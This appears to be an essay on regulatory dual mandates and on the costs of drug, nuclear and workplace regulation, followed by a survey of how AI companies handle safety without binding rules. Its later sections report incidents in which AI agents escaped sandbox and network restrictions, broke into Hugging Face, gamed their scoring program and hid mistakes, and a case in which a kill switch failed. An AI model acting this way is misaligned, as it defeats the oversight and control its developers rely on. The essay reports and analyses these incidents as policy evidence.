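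These figures are worldwide, so the FAA can claim only part of the credit. The American record is also very good. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. Then an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The two 737 MAX crashes aren't counted in the American record because both airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the plane.

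Worldwide, the risk fell by almost three-quarters from the first of those periods to the second, and for nearly all of that time the FAA had a duty to promote aviation. So safety can improve greatly under a dual mandate. Close relations with industry may even have helped. In the late 1990s the FAA joined airlines, manufacturers and unions in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data and agrees on ways to reduce the main risks. By the team's own calculation, the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

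Aviation had other advantages, including better engines, cockpit warning systems and flight simulators. Airlines also have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy their planes and frighten their customers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which neither regulates nor promotes aviation, investigates crashes in the United States and often criticises the FAA in public. Nobody can tell from the accident rate alone how much each of these mattered, or whether an FAA without a promotional duty would have made flying safer.

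### The trouble with learning from inquiries

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone wrong, and rarely investigate agencies with dual mandates that have avoided disaster. Suppose that 20 agencies had dual mandates and 20 did not, and that two in each group suffered a disaster. Someone who read only the inquiries into the first group would find a conflict of interest both times and might blame it, even though disasters were just as common among the agencies without one.

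Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that was one of hundreds at the time can look decisive to them. A conflict of interest that has lasted for decades cannot by itself explain why a disaster happened when it did. MMS had the same conflict for 28 years before Deepwater Horizon. Over that time, companies began drilling in much deeper water while the agency's funding stayed flat. The conflict may help explain why nobody in government corrected this mismatch.

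These objections apply less to the AEC, because documents from the time show officials putting speed first. Vance gave his reason for approving the Detroit reactor before anyone knew how it would turn out. This is good evidence that a promotional duty can change a regulator's decisions, though not that it makes disasters more common.

The North Sea offers the nearest thing to a comparison between combined and separate agencies. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved offshore safety from its energy department, which also promoted oil production, to its workplace safety regulator. Norway set up a separate offshore safety agency in 2004. The Deepwater Horizon commissioners reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the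 same companies operated in both. But Britain had also begun requiring companies to convince the regulator that each installation was safe, while American rules mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures. The difference in death rates could be due as much to that requirement, or to differences in the work itself, as to the separation of safety from promotion.

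## The measured cost of slow and over-cautious regulation

The agencies in those inquiries approved things too readily. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually make the opposite complaint, that officials who fear blame keep useful products from the public. Governments rarely hold an inquiry when a good drug arrives three years late, so the evidence for this complaint is mostly statistical. The best evidence is about medicines, because the FDA has approved more than a thousand new drugs since 1950 and Congress has changed the rules for approving them several times.

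### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Thousands of their babies, mostly in Europe, were born with malformed limbs. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking the company for more evidence. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the application when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe, and might well have approved the drug eventually. If so, delay protected American children by giving the harm time to appear elsewhere.

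Congress responded in 1962 with a much stricter law. Until then, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the company had not shown that the drug was safe. The new law removed the time limit, made companies prove that their drugs worked, and let the FDA stop or change tests on patients. The requirement to prove that drugs worked came from earlier Senate hearings about companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value, and had little to do with thalidomide.

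In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what the law had cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. Extended past 1962, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced.

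A fall in the number of new drugs harms patients only if some of the missing drugs would have worked. Peltzman therefore compared the value of the effective drugs that patients missed with the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He found that the lost value was much larger than the savings, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

The FDA and others argued that the industry had already made the easy discoveries. Peltzman's equation could not have detected this if it happened around 1962, because he had fitted it to earlier years. His comparison with Britain answers the argument better, since a shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced about half as many.

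The law therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs, but the size of the effect is less certain. The annual number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounted for nearly all of that fall, but it was based on only 15 years of data. The paper also left out any gain in safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study, so its estimate can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

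According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, the cost of developing a new drug also rose to an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times what it was in the early 1960s, and development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Companies spent much of that time on their own tests, which hiring more officials would not have shortened.

A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, examines two cases in which the FDA made approval easier. One is the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, which the paper credits with unprecedented net benefits. This shows how much harm a delay can do in an emergency. But these vaccines worked, and a fair test of faster approval would also have to include quickly approved products that failed.

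### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients' groups were pressing the FDA for faster decisions. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the FDA promised to decide on nearly all applications by a deadline. Since 1997, that deadline has been six months for the most important drugs and ten for most others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

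A company could not withhold its fee from a strict FDA reviewer, whereas factories in Gujarat could once do this to their auditors. But companies helped negotiate the FDA's deadlines, and the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed them, so the fees gave it a stake in speed.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the value of the faster reviews from drug sales, review times and withdrawals. They put the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion for companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers. They also described the total as equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, but they calculated this by valuing each year of life at $100,000, not by counting patients who lived longer.

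Philipson and colleagues weighed this against a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the 56,000 figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every such withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The bound was probably too low because it undercounted deaths from one drug, Vioxx. Merck sold Vioxx, an arthritis medicine, from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug for raising the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Most people who suffer a side effect never report it, and the FDA warns against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

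In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers. Their results implied that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country. If 44 percent were fatal, as they assumed, at least 38,000 people died. If each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, then more than 600,000 years of life were lost to Vioxx alone, about twice Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the total gain.

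Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. A more basic problem is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline. If so, faster reviews did not cause those deaths, and the original estimate of a net gain could still be right. Whether the reform did good or harm depends on how one decision out of hundreds would have gone at the old speed, which nobody can test.

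### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA rushed to approve with drugs that it approved without rushing. They found serious safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3 percent of others. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

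The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, the agency's deputy director for drugs, added that it approved most new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, but replied in a 151-page memo that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few mistakes in the records could change the percentages a good deal.

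Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more years of data. They showed that deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. Once the six-month deadline was in place, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before then, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month.

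They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with the others, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

The pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more trouble at any speed. Carpenter and colleagues therefore allowed for the disease, the importance of the drug, and the number of existing treatments. They also compared the drugs with others that had taken about as long to review before deadlines existed, and found the same pattern. Their records of FDA advisory meetings suggested that officials under pressure had less time to discuss warnings and explain risks to doctors.

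Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study still contained errors and had left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the reply to the 2008 study, so he was defending his agency's record, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. There is strong evidence that deadlines make officials bunch their decisions, but weaker evidence that this harms patients.

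*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides some evidence that rushed drug approvals are harmful. It covers approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators made 18.6 percent of them in December, more than twice the average for other months, and approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of deaths and other serious harm.

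US deadlines can't explain the December rush, because it occurred in five places with different rules. The drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and American companies had not timed their applications to fall due then. Cohen and colleagues think officials were hurrying to finish pending applications. They roughly estimated that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they left open whether the rush did more harm than good.

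These results complicate the theory of over-caution, under which a hurried official should say no to be safe. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators say yes because everyone can count approvals at once, whereas harm may take years to appear. A deadline can therefore make an official fear blame for delay instead of blame for harm. A penalty that grows gradually with each week of delay could soften this effect by making any single date matter less.

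### Nuclear power since 1974

The cost of nuclear regulation is harder to measure than that of drug regulation because there have been far fewer reactors than drugs. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975, and critics often blame it for the end of the American nuclear boom. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, when orders stopped. But after the 1973 oil embargo, demand for electricity also grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive, so comparing the years before and after the NRC took over is weak evidence of its effect.

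Studies of construction costs can separate some of the causes. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues used five decades of American data to work out which parts of a nuclear plant had become more expensive. Costs outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers, explained more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only part of the reason. The split between safety rules and other causes is imprecise because a new rule can force builders to redesign a plant and pay supervisors while workers wait.

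In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but fell over time in South Korea, where companies kept building similar plants. This suggests that strict safety rules do not have to make each new reactor more expensive than the last, although critics questioned whether the Korean figures were reliable.

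A faster licence would have done little to prevent the problems with the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed them in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024. During construction, their cost more than doubled and Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt.

Congress nevertheless passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. It cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months or lose some of the hourly fees it charged applicants, a penalty much like the one in the drug law. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging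 new nuclear power. That comes close to restoring the duty to promote nuclear power, which Congress separated from safety regulation in 1974.

The results so far are mostly new rules. In July 2026 the NRC issued a 553-page proposal that *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called possibly the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation. In October it finished a smaller rule, proposed less than seven months earlier, that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. This was the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order, according to the agency's statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Newsroom America also reported that another October rule aims to settle most disputed licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months.

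In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and other important safety questions, partly to meet the order's deadlines. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In 1956 the AEC had tried to keep the same committee's doubts about the Detroit reactor private. These changes may well be sensible, but nobody can yet tell whether they will make reactors cheaper or less safe. Reactors take years to build, and serious accidents are so rare that a higher risk could go unnoticed for decades.

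### How long it takes to write a rule

Slow regulators also delay protection. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant rules that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, completed between 1981 and 2010. The rules took between 15 months and 19 years, averaging seven years and nine months. On average, more than three of those years came after OSHA had published a proposal.

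This average makes the agency look faster than it was, because it leaves out rules that officials had started but not finished. OSHA had been working on a rule about silica dust, which damages the lungs, since 1997. It can issue emergency rules while it works on permanent ones, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble.

Experts and officials blamed the delays on added procedures, changing priorities and strict court review. OSHA's rules took an average of 70 months in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, after Congress and several presidents had added more steps, but the average fell to 91 months in the 2000s. Procedure can't be the whole explanation, because other agencies face many of the same steps. OSHA's process took about 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation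 Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that in some cases the auditors could not tell why a rule had taken so long.

Deadlines may help here too. The nine rules with timetables set by Congress or the courts took an average of 55 months. But Congress had excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of them, and it may have chosen hazards that officials would have treated as urgent anyway.

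GAO also found that expertise could save time. Mine safety inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so their agency already knows a lot about mining when it starts to write a rule. OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces and has to arrange special visits to learn about a hazard. A frontier AI regulator would be more like the mine agency, since it would have only a few companies to visit.

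### What the statistics miss

The hidden victims in the Friedmans' argument are also hard for researchers to count. People harmed by an approved drug have medical records, but to count those harmed by a delay, researchers have to estimate how many people would have taken the drug if it had been on sale and how much it would have helped them. Counting victims is even harder when a company never develops a drug because testing would cost too much. Peltzman could estimate how many drugs were missing but could not identify any of them.

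The same problem applies to nuclear power. When a coal plant runs because nobody built a reactor, its air pollution kills people, but nobody attributes those deaths to the decision not to build. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. Even if that figure is only roughly right, excessive caution about reactors could have caused many more deaths than reactor accidents have.

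Rare disasters distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster approvals save 1,000 lives every year but add a 2 percent yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Disasters would then kill an average of 2,000 people a year, 1,000 more than the faster approvals save. But there is a 77 percent chance that no disaster happens in the first 13 years, the length of the period Carpenter's 2008 study covered. A researcher looking back on those years would probably count 13,000 lives saved and none lost.

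Vioxx was a small disaster of this kind, and it was enough to reverse the result of a careful study. It is just as hard to credit a regulator for a disaster it prevents. If Europeans had not taken thalidomide, Americans would not have learned what Kelsey's delay had spared them, and economists might have counted thalidomide as another good drug held up by the FDA.

### What changes with AI

AI developers release new models within months of each other. If OSHA had started writing a rule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and taken its average time, it would finish in August 2030. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress may take to act. Rules that name particular tests would probably be out of date by the time they took effect, whereas a law that lets officials choose the tests would not need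 rewriting whenever the tests changed.

Individual reviews would also have to be much faster than those for drugs. A drug is the same product after a ten-month review, but by then a frontier model may have several successors. If a regulator took ten months to review every model, the public would only get models that were already ten months old. Developers could keep building during reviews, so the delay need not grow with each generation, but the gap between their newest models and those the public can use would be wider. Developers can also change a model after release, so regulators would have to decide which updates needed another review.

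The harm from a wrong approval depends on how the developer releases the model. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, but a developer cannot take back published weights, so the drug studies understate the harm that hastily approving their release could do. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers more easily than a drug company can withdraw a pill, which makes quick approval more reasonable, as long as someone is monitoring the model and has the power to act. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but reversal would come too late if somebody had already used the model to make a biological weapon.

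An AI regulator may also learn less from delay than the FDA did in 1961. American officials learned of thalidomide's harm from countries that had approved it first, and that harm was limited to the families who had used the drug. A model released in one country can be used against people in another, so waiting for other countries to try it first offers less protection. Releasing a model to a small group first could provide some of the same warning, but only about harms that appear quickly and among the kind of people chosen to test it.

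## How AI companies have behaved without binding rules

A drug company can't sell a medicine until the FDA approves it, but AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how long to test a model and when to release it. California's disclosure law took effect only in January 2026, and the European Union could not enforce its rules on frontier models until that August. If competition makes developers careless, as the race models predict, their record should include neglected promises, hurried tests and safety policies that were loosened when rivals got close. There is some evidence of each, but companies have also sometimes slowed down to their own disadvantage.

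### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments arranged by the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on these promises using 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

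A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, so the scores don't show that companies broke about half their promises. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves. Some signatories do little model development, and Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise quietly or ignored it. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

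The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, a group that includes the companies competing hardest. If competition were the main reason for low scores, these companies should have scored lower than companies such as Adobe and IBM. However, they also had the most money to spend on safety work and the most journalists watching them.

### Grades from outside experts

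The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer scorecard that covers more of today's major AI companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
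| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

Every company did badly on existential safety, which concerns whether it could keep control of much more capable systems. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such control, so a low grade may reflect the state of the science as much as a company's effort.

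The grades are judgments, and the institute campaigns for limits on AI development. One of the seven graders, Robert Trager, co-wrote some of the race models described earlier, and another runs Encode, an advocacy group. But a panel biased towards regulation would be more likely to grade all the companies too low than to rank them in the wrong order.

As in the White House study, the leading companies scored better than those behind them. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this because its weaker teams cut safety to catch up. A simpler explanation is that richer companies can afford more safety staff and longer reports. Nine companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

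### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before the planned release. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. People familiar with the testing blamed the shorter schedule on pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster.

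Both explanations could be true. OpenAI was releasing models much more often than in 2023, so each was a smaller step from the last and arguably needed less checking. The institute's graders put OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, citing its wide range of tests and outside testers. But a short test is most likely to miss dangers that take a skilled person weeks to uncover, and automating the easier checks does little to find them.

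Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety report weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, though the public could already use the model. Companies rarely publish how long they tested a model, so most of the evidence on testing time comes from leaks about one company. That is not enough to show a trend across the industry.

### Promises to stop

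The evidence is better for changes in written policy, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Most leading developers have a written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about it. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements it identifies include conditions for halting a model's release or development.

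A promise to halt is the hardest kind for a company to keep, because a company that stops loses ground to every rival that continues. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. According to *Time* magazine, the company now promises to delay only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could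 not be built safely, but the company alone would make that judgment.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its *Preparedness Framework* so that it could adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

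These clauses are the clearest evidence that competition affects how much care developers promise, because the companies give their rivals as the reason. They have a serious argument for the clauses, since in Gan's model restraint by one company achieved far less than a common rule, and a company that fell behind would also lose influence over the field. But that argument supports a common rule and doesn't show that the industry can do without one.

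Competition between developers does not explain every loosened policy. Between 2024 and 2026, the four companies also dropped their bans on military uses, and they began seeking defence contracts. A company with no rivals might have done the same for the money or to please the government.

The law may also influence what companies promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the models covered by California and EU rules. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published plan, which makes promises more credible but gives companies a reason to promise less.

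### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It had set up these AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents obtained some private data, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

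OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because the test's designers had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Agents joined the attack mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored them, even when they recognised that it went beyond their assignment.

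Competition is harder to blame for the incident than for the policy changes. Immature methods and human error both contributed. OpenAI found that some of its training had unintentionally rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. In late May, one team noticed agents using the internet and leaving each other messages, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp how serious this was.

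OpenAI also had tools that would have helped but did not use them in these tests. For example, it already had other AI systems checking the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents in the tests got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company in a hurry would be tempted to avoid that expense, but so would a company with no competitors if it had never seen a test go so badly wrong. No published document shows that anyone at OpenAI weighed the risk and chose speed.

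The outside investigation could not settle this either, because it covered the agents, not the managers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. When they complained that their data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them more.

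The investigators wrote that they had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR took no fee, but it depended on OpenAI for access.

METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents defying their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe had happened at Anthropic. Because the companies share both methods and competitive pressures, the spread of these incidents does not help to show how much each contributed.

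In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, some nearly a year old. In these incidents, its models hid mistakes, looked for passwords they had no permission to use and put files on public websites. OpenAI said the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It gave itself six working days to tell the public about clear cases and twelve for cases needing a minor investigation. More complicated cases can take longer. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure, but if colleagues disagree, the company makes the final decision.

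Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that weak internal controls and unexpectedly fast progress had contributed to the incidents. Many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented a lot of them. The METR and Redwood researchers, however, expected better security alone to fail as agents became more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

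### OpenAI's two pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its development, which a simple race model would not predict. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training through repeated trial and scoring) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also had evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in its safety policy. That policy had promised a pause in development at this level, Fortune (2026) reported, and this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

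OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It published no figures, though the computing power it now uses for monitoring is a continuing expense. It had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, so even a company that cared only about profit would have needed to do some of this work. Outsiders could not verify OpenAI's account of the length and extent of the pause.

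Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had worried OpenAI, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, but it also had a commercial reason to continue while its closest rival paused. Both companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

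The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, an OpenAI research model used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. The month before, OpenAI had said that after the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It may not have classed this alert as one of the most serious. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

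OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Later that month it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The new monitoring caught the escape, but the August pause had not made the training environment secure. Two weeks was evidently too short, and only OpenAI could have judged that when it restarted.

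### Safety cases that the company reads itself

During the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI called full ones an "aspirational north star" for AI because it is too poorly understood for the same rigour.

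OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the evidence of safety falls short, the company says it will halt training or hold back the release.

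An internal advisory group at OpenAI may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The foundation is a non-profit, but it owns a large share of the company, so it gains when the company does well. OpenAI has to convince its own reviewers, whereas an oil company in British waters has to convince a government regulator. Outside testers do, however, examine OpenAI's most capable models before release.

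### Selling a dangerous model to fewer people

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it only to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but probably fewer than it might seem, because the model was expensive to run and the announcement advertised its abilities to large companies that could pay for it later. Outside testing did at least confirm that the danger was real. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts.

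OpenAI has taken the same approach, restricting some abilities useful in hacking or biology to vetted experts. 日本時事新聞 reports that it charges three times as much for its newest restricted life sciences model as for the previous one, so limiting who can buy a model does not always mean earning less from it.

Restricting a model's release also does nothing about dangers inside the laboratory. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

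### Whether good practices spread

Amodei's claim that companies copy each other's good practices fits part of this record. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But governments also contributed. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such policies.

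Looser safety policies have also spread among companies. The same kind of competition that encouraged companies to adopt a safety policy also gave them a reason to weaken the clause that would most hurt their business. A company gives up little by publishing a policy that attracts recruits, but it could lose its place in the market during a long pause. The race to the top may therefore work badly for practices that slow a company down, even when outsiders can see them.

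Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to act on its principles. In the best-known example, the company held back its first Claude chatbot in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. The delay hurt Anthropic commercially and gave the public at most a few extra months before the race began.

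Giving outsiders more access is a promising test of Amodei's theory of a race to the top, because it makes companies' other promises easier to check. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and by November the company had begun working with them. The White House accord that leading companies signed that autumn encourages similar steps. If competitors give evaluators equally deep access and maintain it after a damaging report, that will be better evidence for the theory than another published policy.

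### The people who leave

Competition for staff is central to the race to the top, so safety-minded employees' opinions of their employers matter. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *Digital Market Reports*.

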